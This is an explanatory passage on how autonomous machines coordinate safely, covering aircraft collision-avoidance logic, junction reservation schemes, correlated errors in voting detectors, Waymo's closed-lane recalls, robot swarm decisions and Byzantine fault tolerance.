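The rules now explicitly require a pilot who receives a resolution advisory to follow it at once, even against a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre the opposite way. The pilot reports "TCAS RA", and answers any contrary instruction with "Unable, TCAS RA". From then until the conflict is over, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path and is not responsible for keeping it apart from the others.

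This gives a machine priority over a human expert, which needs justification. In the last half minute, the machine has fresher information because it updates its measurements every second, while ground radar takes 4 to 10 seconds. It also receives the direction chosen by the other aircraft's system. Perhaps most importantly, one crew can't safely abandon a joint plan while the other is still carrying it out. However, warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence over TCAS II, and pilots may refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft.

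Crews don't always comply. FAA guidance reproduced by the Flight Safety Foundation lists reasons they hesitate, including the controller's clearance and fear of later FAA scrutiny. Other crews misunderstand the advice. Researchers found 15 cases in French airspace in 2004 and 2005 in which pilots responded to "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with the opposite of the required maneuver. Version 7.1 of the system replaced that message with "Level off, level off".

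Another solution is to let the autopilot respond while the pilot supervises. This removes the pilot's reaction delay and much of the scope for misunderstanding. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from a European air traffic research programme, argues for this approach because pilots often don't respond exactly as TCAS II expects. Airbus already offers the function, and about a third of its A320-family and A330 aircraft had it enabled in September 2021.

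The system also had to work better when a crew disobeyed it. The version in use at Überlingen could reverse its advice, but not if the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude as they converged, which is what happens when both descend together. Lincoln Laboratory (2018), an American research centre that tested the logic, dates the proposed correction to 2004. EUROCONTROL counts eight more such cases in European airspace in the five years after the collision.

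Version 7.1 detects this pattern. It tells the crew that is obeying to reverse, and changes the other crew's advice to match what they are already doing. It does this only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the original advisory, to give the pilots time to respond, and at least 4 seconds remain. At Überlingen, those limits would have allowed a reversal between 26 and 4 seconds before the collision. The Boeing would have climbed while the Tupolev continued down. Nobody can be sure this would have saved them, but the original advice could not work once the Tupolev's crew had rejected it.

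In this situation, the software also stops giving priority to the aircraft with the lower address. Otherwise, that aircraft could hold the other to a plan that its own crew wasn't following. A protocol is hard to correct when thousands of machines already depend on it. Europe made version 7.1 compulsory for larger aircraft in December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

### How ACAS X computes its advice

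TCAS II consists of many hand-written rules, and changing one can affect the others in unexpected ways. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a large table of numbers that a computer worked out in advance.

Like the later version of Electric Elves, ACAS X uses a Markov decision process to find the best response to each situation. For an aircraft that can climb or descend, a situation consists of five values: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft are too close horizontally. The process assigns a very large penalty to a collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

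The computer starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards. Written in terms of costs, the calculation for each situation s and possible advisory a is

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

C is the immediate cost. The sum covers every situation s′ that might come next, P is the probability of s′, and the last term is the cost of the best advisory in s′. The probabilities allow for other aircraft changing course at random and for pilots responding late.

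Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a collision and 10 to an advisory. If the chance of collision is 2% with no advisory and 0.2% with an advisory to climb, the expected penalty is 20 with no advisory and 2 + 10 = 12 with one, so the system advises the pilots to climb. If the chances are 0.5% and 0.05%, the expected penalties are 5 and 10.5, so it issues no advisory.

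In flight, the system's measurements contain errors, so it averages the costs over the situations that fit the measurements, weighting each by its probability. For example, there may be a 70% chance that the other aircraft is slightly above and a 30% chance that it is slightly below. If going towards it has a cost of 40 and going away has a cost of 12, the average cost of climbing is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 12 = 31.6. The average cost of descending is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 40 = 20.4, so descending is the better choice.

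The finished table contains some results that few people would write as rules. Katz and colleagues show that when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude but still have time, it can be best to wait until it is clear which will be higher, because an early instruction might send one aircraft the wrong way. The table also contains no advice for cases where a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending would prevent it.

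ACAS X uses the same messages between aircraft as TCAS II, because the two systems will share the sky for years. When a message rules out climbing, the software adds a very large penalty to every climb and then chooses the option with the lowest total penalty. The agreement therefore constrains the optimisation, and the two aircraft don't need the same software to respect it.

In European simulations of 12 million flight hours, ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, issued 638 resolution advisories, compared with 1,624 from TCAS II. It also reduced the remaining collision risk by 16% to 24% when crews followed the advisories, and by about 47% when one crew didn't. Fewer unnecessary alarms should make pilots more willing to trust the remaining ones, though a simulation can't show that. ACAS Xa was slightly less effective than TCAS II between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had collision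 avoidance. EU rules (2025) let larger turbine aircraft carry either ACAS Xa or TCAS II version 7.1.

Versions for uncrewed aircraft can also turn left or right, which makes agreement harder. Vertically, it always works for one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. But two aircraft that meet head-on should both turn right or both turn left, while if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. When their paths cross at an angle, the best combination is less obvious, and ACAS Xu, the version for larger uncrewed aircraft, uses a second table just to choose the message. Road vehicles face this difficulty all the time because they can't pass over one another, so they mostly have to agree on who uses the same piece of road first.

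### Reserving space at a junction

In *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, Dresner and Stone (2008) proposed that automated cars should reserve a path through a junction. A computer at the junction, called the intersection manager, divides the road surface into a grid of small tiles and records which car will occupy each tile at each moment.

1. An approaching car sends a request with its arrival time, speed, lane, intended turn and size.
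2. The manager simulates the car's path and notes which tiles it would occupy, and when.
3. If no other car has booked any of those tiles at those times, the manager reserves them and confirms. Otherwise it refuses.
4. A car with a reservation must arrive as agreed. If it can't, it cancels or asks for a different time.
5. A car without a reservation slows down, asks again and stops before the junction if it has to.
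6. After crossing, the car reports that it has left.

The basic policy is first come, first served. Cars from different directions can cross at almost the same moment, as long as they never need the same tile at once.

In Dresner and Stone's simulations, reservations caused far less delay than traffic lights or stop signs. Much of the saving comes from not making cars wait at an empty junction. If a light is red for 30 seconds of every minute, half the cars arrive during red and wait 15 seconds on average, so the average delay is at least 7.5 seconds even when there is no other traffic. With reservations, a lone car doesn't have to slow down. The advantage shrinks as the junction fills up, because two cars can't occupy the same tile at the same time.

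Lost messages mostly cause delays. If a request is lost, the car has no reservation and doesn't enter. If the confirmation is lost, the manager holds space that nobody uses. A car that breaks down halfway across is more dangerous, because other cars have valid reservations for the tiles it is blocking.

In *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles* (2008), Dresner and Stone simulated vehicles that failed in an intersection and compared an intersection manager that carried on as usual with managers that responded to the failure. Far fewer vehicles crashed when the manager stopped granting reservations to cross and warned the cars already on their way.

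Even with a prompt warning, some cars won't be able to stop in time. At 50 km/h, a car one second away from the obstacle has 14 metres left. If the warning takes half a second, 7 metres remain, but the car needs 12 metres to stop, even braking hard at 8 m/s². Tight spacing makes the junction efficient but leaves little room for a failure, so a designer would have to give up some of the time saved to allow larger gaps. A car should also brake for any obstacle its own sensors detect, even if its reservation allows it to proceed.

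Human drivers weaken the scheme further because they can't send a precise request or reliably time their arrival at a particular tile to within a fraction of a second. Dresner and Stone's extension keeps traffic lights for them and lets an automated car reserve a path through a red light if it won't conflict with anyone who has a green light. The manager must then keep clear all the space that a human driver with a green light might use.

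Even a small share of human drivers makes this necessary most of the time. If 10% of cars have human drivers and 20 cars arrive during one cycle of the lights, the chance that all 20 are automated is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If only 1% have human drivers, the chance is about 82%. Pedestrians and cyclists also need time to cross, and most can't reserve it. Reservations therefore suit a port or a closed industrial site much better than an ordinary city street.

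### Negotiating in words

A fixed protocol covers only the situations its designers foresaw. A car may have no standard message for asking a van to reverse a few metres so that a third vehicle can get out. Natural language could express such a request, and a human driver could understand it too.

In *Towards Natural Language Communication for Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Self-Play*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2025) had large language models make high-level decisions for vehicles in a driving simulator and write messages to one another. The vehicles had to avoid an imminent collision or keep traffic moving. After each attempt, the models discussed what had happened and revised how they would drive and communicate. Vehicles whose models had practiced this way coordinated better than those whose models had not.

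Judging such a system requires both its collision rate and its success rate, because a car that never pulls out will avoid collisions but never complete a merge. Tests also need to include partners the vehicles haven't trained with. In self-play, models practise with one another and can develop habits that work within the group but fail with a different manufacturer's car or a human driver. A simulator can't reproduce everything that happens on a real street, where a partner may be mistaken, dishonest or silent.

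Ordinary language is also a risky way to make a commitment that has to hold within seconds. "Go ahead" doesn't specify which car should go, by when or through which gap. TCAS II's fixed messages, such as "do not climb", can express very little, but every unit interprets them in the same way. A sensible combination would let vehicles discuss an unusual problem in words and then confirm the result in a fixed format that specifies the vehicles, the place and the time. The time a language model takes to write and interpret a message also matters.

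### A protocol for the taxi and the van

At the cones, the taxi and the van need a tie-break that both can work out from the same information. They could give priority to the vehicle whose own lane is open, which is the van, and use identification numbers only when that doesn't settle it. Going by the time of each request would be less reliable, because their clocks may disagree slightly and each might calculate that its own request came first. Using numbers alone would be unfair on a road, because a taxi with a high number would lose every tie. It could need the rule every day, while an airliner may need it only a few times in its life.

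The machines also need an action that stays safe if messages stop. No exchange of confirmations can make both machines certain that they agree, because the sender of the last message never knows whether it arrived. It helps if the vehicle that gives way makes the first promise. If a taxi sends "I will wait for 20 seconds" to a van and the message is lost, the taxi only wastes 20 seconds. If the taxi instead sends "I am going now" and relies on the van to stop, a lost message could cause a crash.

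The taxi's promise to wait has to expire, or the taxi might wait forever for a van that has parked. Suppose the promise lasts 20 seconds, the van needs 8 seconds to clear the narrow stretch, and the designers allow 2 seconds for radio delay and clock errors. The van must then set off within 20 − 8 − 2 = 10 seconds of the taxi's promise, or get a new promise. The taxi should still check that the road is empty before it moves, since the van may have stalled halfway.

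People can give orders that conflict with the agreement. The rule from aviation doesn't transfer directly, because a police officer beside the cones may know about an ambulance or a gas leak that neither vehicle can detect. The officer's order should override the agreement, but the taxi must then cancel the agreement, tell the van, and wait until it can see that the van has stopped or passed. A remote assistant is more like the controller at Überlingen, who had only a partial view, and may not know about the agreement. If the assistant tells the taxi to go when it has agreed to wait, the taxi's software should refuse, show the assistant the agreement, and ask again once the agreement has expired.

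An order to stop is usually easier to accept than an order to go, since a waiting taxi can safely keep waiting. Once the taxi is in the oncoming lane, waiting is no longer safe. It should then finish crossing or return to its own side, taking whichever clear route is quicker, unless someone is directly in front of it.

Finally, the rules must not leave everyone waiting. Four cars that reach a junction together can each give way to the car on the right and never move, much as the robotaxis in San Francisco blocked one another. Reservations can cause a similar problem when a car at the back of a lane books the space the car in front needs. The front car then can't get a reservation, and the rear car can't get past it to use its own. Dresner and Stone dealt with this by having the manager refuse requests from cars further back in a lane after it had turned down one closer to the junction.

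Two vehicles can also get stuck because they behave the same way. They both wait, set off, brake and try again at the same time. If each picks one of five waiting times at random, they choose the same one a fifth of the time, and the chance of three clashes in a row is 1 in 125. A random delay doesn't help if the taxi and the van are already facing each other with cars behind them. One of them has to reverse, and if neither can do so safely, the taxi should stop negotiating and call a person.

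## Combining the judgements of several machines

The taxi and the van can agree on who goes first and still misunderstand the worker at the cones. Combining the judgements of three cars that saw the worker wave could correct the mistake, but it helps less when the cars tend to make the same one.

### What a majority vote gains

Take three detectors that report whether a road is blocked, each of them wrong 1% of the time. The group gives whichever answer at least two of them give, so it is wrong when exactly two detectors are wrong or when all three are. If each has a chance p of error and the errors are independent, the group's chance of error is

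3p²(1 − p) + p³

The factor of 3 counts the different pairs of machines that can be wrong. With p = 0.01, the probability that the vote is wrong is 0.000297 + 0.000001 = 0.000298, or about 0.03%, which makes errors about 34 times rarer than with a single machine.

If half of each detector's errors instead come from causes that affect all three, such as low sun or a type of barrier missing from the training data, then all three are wrong together in 0.5% of cases, and voting does not help. The other errors, about 0.5% for each detector, are still independent, and voting reduces them to roughly 3 × 0.005² = 0.0075%. Altogether, the group is wrong about 0.51% of the time, about half as often as a single detector.

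| Share of errors common to all three | Group's error rate | Improvement on one detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 34-fold |
| 10% | 0.12% | 8-fold |
| 50% | 0.51% | 2-fold |
| All | 1% | None |

If the detectors share even 10% of their errors, most of the benefit of combining them is lost, and adding more detectors doesn't restore it. A hundred detectors with the same shared errors would still be wrong 0.5% of the time. Halving the shared errors would nearly halve the group's error rate.

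Machines that combine probabilities instead of votes have the same problem. Suppose each of the three cars, starting from even odds, puts the probability that the wave means "come through" at 80%. Each car's evidence favours that reading by 4 to 1. If the evidence is independent, the odds multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98.5%. But if the cars run the same software and saw the wave from the same side, they have supplied only one piece of evidence, and the figure should stay near 80%. A taxi that multiplies the odds anyway will greatly overestimate the chance that it is being waved across the centre line.

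### Stopping on a single vote

A majority vote gives the same weight to missing a hazard and stopping on a clear road. A more cautious designer could make the car stop if even one detector reports a hazard. The table compares the two rules when each detector misses 1% of real hazards and raises a false alarm on 1% of clear roads.

| Rule | Missed hazards, independent errors | False stops, independent errors | Missed hazards, half of errors common | False stops, half of errors common |
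|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Majority of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.51% | 0.51% |
| Stop if any one says stop | 0.0001% | 2.97% | 0.50% | 1.99% |

With independent errors, the cautious rule misses one hazard in a million, but it stops the car about 3% of the time when the road is clear. If one decision in 100 involves a real hazard, the rule causes about 9,800 more false stops than majority voting for each additional hazard it catches. That may be acceptable for a slow delivery robot on an empty pavement, but a car at 130 km/h that braked hard so often for no reason would cause collisions behind it.

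The cautious rule looks much worse when the detectors share half their errors. It misses almost as many hazards as the majority vote and makes about four times as many false stops. It is useful when one detector can detect hazards that the others cannot, so it suits a car that combines a camera with a radar better than one with three identical cameras.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

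Software engineers have tried to get independent errors through N-version programming, in which different people write versions of the same program, and the versions run side by side and vote. The idea came from hardware, where duplicate parts work well because they usually wear out at different times. Software doesn't wear out, as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out, so the gain depends on whether different versions contain different design faults.

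Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 programs that students at two American universities had written. The programs had to analyse simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. All the students worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment.

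The researchers then ran every program on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had checked extensively. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight programs failed at once.

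Each of the 27 programs failed on less than 1% of the million tests. Even if each had failed independently on a full 1%, a rough calculation puts the chance of eight failing together on any of the tests at less than 1 in 5,000. Knight and Leveson used a statistical model to reject the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, at the 99% confidence level, in a passage that the engineer Jack Ganssle quotes on his blog.

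The experiment used only one problem, and most of the programmers had only a few months of work experience. It also counted a program as failing if any of 241 results was wrong, so two programs could fail on the same input with different wrong answers, and a voting system might detect the difference. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they accused some of them of misrepresenting it. The finding is still strong evidence against assuming that programs fail independently just because different people wrote them, though it doesn't show that a second version is useless.

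### Why separate designs fail together

Knight and Leveson suspected that people make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had caused the most difficulty, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Detectors that share no code can still be wrong about the same scenes, simply because those scenes are difficult. Suppose three detectors are each wrong 60% of the time in the most confusing 1% of scenes, and 0.4% of the time in the rest. Each detector is then wrong about 1% of the time overall. In the confusing scenes, the majority is wrong 65% of the time, because voting helps only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Overall, the majority is wrong about 0.65% of the time, which is only a third less often than a single detector.

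Detectors that learn from data have further reasons to make the same mistakes. Two companies may train different networks on similar pictures of roadworks, and both sets may lack the same unusual barriers. Asking one model many times is probably even less useful than asking different models. When Yuan and colleagues gave their robot arm an ambiguous instruction, all ten proposed movements went to the same hole, so a vote among them would have hidden the ambiguity.

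Language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing programs, and people have begun experimenting with many versions again, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software blog Shape of Code. This solves the old problem of cost, but it doesn't make the versions independent. If one language model writes them all, patterns in its output are another common cause of errors, and every version will reproduce any mistake in the specification.

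Testing can measure how often detectors fail together, but not when joint failures are very rare. If a group makes no joint errors in n independent trials, the designers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that joint failures happen less than once in a billion hours would therefore take three billion hours without one, or more than 340,000 years on a single machine. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

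### Using disagreement as a warning

A disagreement between two programs can reveal a problem, even though neither can outvote the other. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 system in which two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a short delay, and the crew can continue the flight and land using backup procedures. In a Swedish railway system, signals turn red if two programs disagree.

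A driverless taxi could stop and ask a remote assistant when its detectors disagree. If it has two detectors, each wrong 1% of the time and sharing half their errors, only one would be wrong in about 1% of cases, and the disagreement would prompt the taxi to ask for help. In another 0.5%, both would give the same wrong answer and the taxi would not ask.

Asking a person about every disagreement can also take up a lot of human time. In Yuan and colleagues' cup task, the robot that did this needed help more than twice as often as the one running their system. A designer could instead have the car settle harmless disagreements itself and call a person only when the possible answers lead to very different actions.

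### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Waymo's robotaxis show how vehicles with the same software can make similar mistakes. They began driving on freeways in November 2025 and repeatedly entered closed lanes in 2026. The dates below come from Waymo's June filing (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026) and three later news reports: Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Associated Press, 2026), Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), and Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* (in Vietnamese).

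| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 17 June | Waymo files a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo begins returning cars to freeways with new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo records eight more closed-lane incidents, probably including the one on 5 November |
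| 5 November | Three cars enter an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo narrows the conditions in which its cars may drive |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides nationwide |
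| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles |

Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, and Waymo reported no collisions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) still called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering places where people were working.

Nothing in the June filing or these reports suggests that the cars voted or consulted one another. The case shows only that vehicles running the same software can make the same mistake. It cannot show how strongly their errors are linked, because the filing does not include the number of Waymo cars that passed the same cones correctly.

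That missing number matters. If 100 cars passed a closure, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading it, three or more would enter at about one in 6,700 such closures. If the cones were confusing enough to give each car a 3% chance of error, three would enter on average. Accounts of the Burlingame incident also differ. Kelety and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describe a single incident, while Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the three cars entered on separate occasions. If they arrived close together, the cars behind may also have been following the one in front.

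According to the filing, the May incidents happened because the software failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A vote among the cars on what the cones meant could help only with the first problem. If the software recognised that a lane was closed but gave more priority to avoiding another hazard, seven cars could all have correctly identified the closed lane and still driven into it.

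Waymo's June update addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they might be in roadworks. The company also enabled more remote assistance for cars that had already entered. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the DMV as saying the Burlingame incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". The update evidently did not cover every kind of closure, although the public accounts don't show whether the November cars failed for the same reasons as those in May. Rivers reports that, as of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

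Similar errors have one advantage for Waymo. Once one car has entered a closure, the company has good reason to expect that others will too, so it can close that stretch of road to the whole fleet without a vote. Someone, or some software, still has to notice the first mistake quickly, and the car that made it may report that everything is normal.

### Other drivers as voters

A fleet can get more independent judgements from road users who don't run its software. The incident on 6 November involved a traffic break. Hogan, who has driven in California, explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a patrol car with flashing lights zigzags slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that workers can clear something from the road ahead. Hogan had never heard of the practice when first encountering it, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car.

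Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the Waymo car tried to get past, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. A car that counted the behaviour of nearby drivers as votes might have noticed that they were all hanging back. But several human drivers can make the same mistake. At the school bus in Austin, five of the six vehicles that passed illegally had human drivers, and a car that copied the majority would have joined them. Other drivers' behaviour is a better reason to slow down than to go ahead, because stopping unnecessarily usually does less harm than going ahead wrongly.

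A second car can also help if it runs the same software but sees the scene from a different position. In the collision behind Waymo's other November recall, crossing vehicles hid the officer who had stopped the car. Tiền Phong reports that when the junction cleared, the car set off without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Another Waymo car on the far side might have seen the officer's signal. In the freeway closures, a second car with the same view of the cones would probably have helped much less.

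### How 100 small robots choose

Road vehicles rarely try to decide as a group, but researchers build robot swarms to do this. A swarm has no leader and each robot communicates only with those nearby, so no single robot can collect and count all the votes.

Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues (2016), in *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots*, tested a method loosely based on how honeybees choose a nest. A Kilobot is a robot 3.3 centimetres across that moves on vibrating legs at up to 1 centimetre a second and sends infrared messages about 20 centimetres. The researchers put 100 of them in the middle of an arena with a red site at one end and a blue site at the other. Beacons under the floor sent messages rating the red site twice as good as the blue one. Half the robots started out favouring red and half favouring blue.

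Each robot repeats these steps.

1. It visits the site it currently favours and measures its quality.
2. It returns to the central area, called the nest, and broadcasts its preference while moving around. It broadcasts for twice as long if it favours the better site.
3. It collects the preferences of its neighbours, adds its own and adopts the majority view. If there is a tie, it keeps its current preference.
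4. It sets off for the site it now favours.

Robots that favour the better site spend more time advertising it, so their neighbours are more likely to hear about it. The swarm gradually shifts towards that site even though no robot compares the two directly. Repeated visits also average out random measurement errors, but they would not remove an error shared by all the robots, such as one caused by a beacon that sent every visitor the wrong quality.

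### Speed against accuracy

Valentini and colleagues compared this majority rule with the voter model, in which a robot copies one randomly chosen neighbour. They showed with mathematical models that the majority rule reaches a decision faster but makes more mistakes. This trade-off depended mainly on how many neighbours' opinions each robot considers.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that 60% of the opinions around a robot happen to favour the worse site. If the robot copies one at random, it has a 60% chance of choosing that site. The chance rises to 68% if it follows the majority of five opinions, and to 85% with 25. Because the majority rule amplifies whichever option is ahead, the swarm settles quickly, usually on the better site, whose supporters advertise for longer. But an early lead for the worse site can grow before the robots have gathered enough evidence to reverse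 it.

This differs from the result for three detectors, where more votes made the group more accurate. The detectors all make fresh observations before they vote, whereas Kilobots often repeat what they heard from one another. The opinions of 25 neighbours may therefore be based on only a few visits to the sites. A designer who wants accuracy can make each robot listen to fewer neighbours and leave more time for visits.

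The robots also have to mix. If those favouring red gather near the red site and those favouring blue near the blue one, each robot mostly meets others that share its opinion, and the swarm can become deadlocked. Valentini and colleagues gave the Kilobots movement routines to keep them mixed in the nest. Cars cannot drive around to sample opinions, and a queue of cars behind the same lorry is very poorly mixed.

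This method is too slow for urgent decisions on a road, such as whether to brake for a child. The centre of the nest was 50 centimetres from each site, so even at top speed a Kilobot needed 50 seconds to get there, and the swarm needs several rounds of visits to decide. It can still use the method to choose a place to search or build.

### When some members lie

So far, every voter has given the same answer to everyone, but a faulty or malicious machine might send "go" to one neighbour and "wait" to another. Computer scientists call such a machine Byzantine, after a puzzle about generals who must agree on an attack even though some of them are traitors. The term covers any behaviour, whether it results from a broken radio or deliberate lying.

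If all votes go to one trusted counter, three members can cope with one bad vote. Without a trusted counter, they can't. Suppose robot A sends an instruction to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. B hears "go" from A, but C claims that A said "wait". There are two possible explanations:

- C is faulty, and A really told both of them to go. B should then follow A and go.
- A is faulty, and told B to go and C to wait. C has reported this honestly.

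B gets the same messages in both cases, so it must act the same way. Since it has to follow A when C is faulty, it will also go when A is faulty. By the same reasoning, C follows what it heard from A and waits, so two honest robots do opposite things.

Adding a fourth robot, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each tell the other two what A told them, then take the majority of the three versions they have. If A says "go" and C lies to B about it, B still has "go" from A and D. If A is the liar and sends two "go" messages and one "wait", the other three exchange them, end up with the same list and all choose "go".

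More generally, suppose a group has n members, of which up to f may be faulty. The faulty ones may stay silent, so the others must be able to decide after hearing from only n − f members. But the silent members might just be slow, in which case all f faulty ones could be among those that replied. For honest replies to outnumber false ones, n − 2f must be greater than f, which means

n > 3f

Four members can tolerate one fault, seven can tolerate two and 100 can tolerate 33. Digital signatures relax this limit if messages also arrive within a known time, because one member can no longer alter another's message undetected. Aircraft collision avoidance cannot use this kind of protection, because a TCAS II encounter often involves only two aircraft and each must rely on the other's message.

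This rule guarantees that the honest members agree, but they may still be wrong. A fault shared by many members can also break that guarantee. A group of 40 cars can tolerate 13 faulty ones, but if 30 run the same software, a single bad update could make all 30 faulty at once. Designers should therefore consider how many cars share each version of the software as well as the total number of cars.

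### Making bad robots pay

In an open swarm, where new robots can join, nobody knows in advance how many members will be faulty or dishonest (f). One dishonest robot might register under many names to outvote the others, which is called a Sybil attack. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) used a token economy to deal with harmful robots. They recorded it on a blockchain, a shared record that many robots hold copies of, so no single robot can rewrite it. *Toychain* (2024), a simple blockchain for swarm research, draws on this work.

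*Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) shows how tokens can work when robots train a shared model. A robot needs tokens to take part, earns more by contributing a useful update, and loses some if its update is harmful. Creating extra identities doesn't help a robot that has no tokens to give them, and a robot that keeps sending bad updates gradually loses its influence.

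However, an attacker can earn trust before doing harm. In the 2024 simulations, "smart" harmful robots sent updates that followed the current training trend and collected tokens, which they could later use to manipulate the model. When there were three or more such robots, they consistently gained more tokens than the honest ones. Checking past behaviour is therefore weak protection against a machine that behaves well on purpose, although it may still identify one with a broken sensor.

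Another defence is to ignore estimates that differ too much from the rest, much as vehicles in cooperative perception look for contradictions between reports. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) tested an earlier method of this kind, by Strobel and colleagues, in simulation. When a harmful robot with a simple strategy joined a healthy swarm every two minutes, the swarm still reached the correct estimate. But once harmful robots had driven the estimate towards zero, new honest robots could not correct it. If the true value is 0.6 and the swarm's estimate is already near zero, the method ignores an honest report of 0.6 because it differs too much from that estimate.

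The 2026 paper proposes that the robots govern their own membership through a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose rules run as software on the blockchain. Its detection method first looks for three or more robots that submit identical or nearly identical estimates, which may indicate collusion. If it finds none, it looks for outliers. Harmful robots can use the same logic against honest ones. Honest robots with good sensors should also produce very similar estimates, so a rule that punishes agreement needs other evidence, such as where each robot was when it took its measurement.

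## Measuring whether cooperation makes the system safer

Remote assistance, radio messages and voting can prevent mistakes, but they also cause new ones. Measuring whether they make a fleet safer requires counting both. Crashes matter most, but they are rare and have many causes, so a fleet also needs measures that track a decision from when the car first detects uncertainty to what happened on the road.

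### What to count

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Questions per 1,000 miles | Whether the car asked about the right things |
| Unsafe acts without a request | Dangerous or illegal actions the car chose alone, per million miles | Mistakes that nobody noticed |
| Wrong answers | Share of checked answers that were wrong | Whether the car acted on them |
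| Time to answer | Median, slowest 1% and longest wait | Cars that stopped waiting and acted |
| Stoppages | Number, length and location | Dangerous driving that kept traffic moving |
| Crashes and injuries | Number per million miles, by severity | Which part of the system caused or prevented them |

The Austin school bus incident would count as a request, a wrong answer and an illegal pass, but not as a crash.

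Unsafe acts that a car takes without requesting human help are the hardest to count, because the car flags nothing for review when its software detects no uncertainty. A company has to look for them in sources such as police reports, complaints and a random sample of video from times when the car made no request.

Companies already collect some of the other figures. Waymo told Senator Markey that it scores its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional tracks how long its agents take to connect and resolve a request. Neither included the results in its letter.

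### Why fewer requests can mean less safety

A car may request help less often because it has become more capable or because it has become less cautious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet meets 1,000 ambiguous situations every million miles. Human agents give a wrong answer 1% of the time, and the car always acts on the wrong answer. The old software requests help with 400 of these situations and makes a mistake in 1% of the 600 it handles alone.

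Two new versions of the software each halve the number of requests for human help. One is more capable, and errs in 0.5% of the decisions it makes without help. The other is as skilled as the old software but less cautious. It no longer requests help in 200 of the harder situations, and it gets 5% of those wrong.

| Per million miles | Old software | More capable | Less cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
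| Requests | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Unsafe acts without a request | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Unsafe acts after a wrong answer | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| All unsafe acts | 10 | 6 | 18 |

A company that published only its request rate would report the same 50% improvement for both versions, although one is much safer than the old software and the other is much more dangerous. Waymo told Markey that improvements to its software have "materially reduced" requests per mile, which could be true of either version. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo also decided to have its cars send fewer requests about dark traffic lights, and a drop in requests alone would not show whether that change made them safer.

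A rising request rate could likewise mean either that the software has got worse or that the company has expanded into a more difficult city.

### Why companies keep their request rates secret

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how many remote sessions they had per mile or per trip, and what share of those sessions changed the car's driving plan. His office reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

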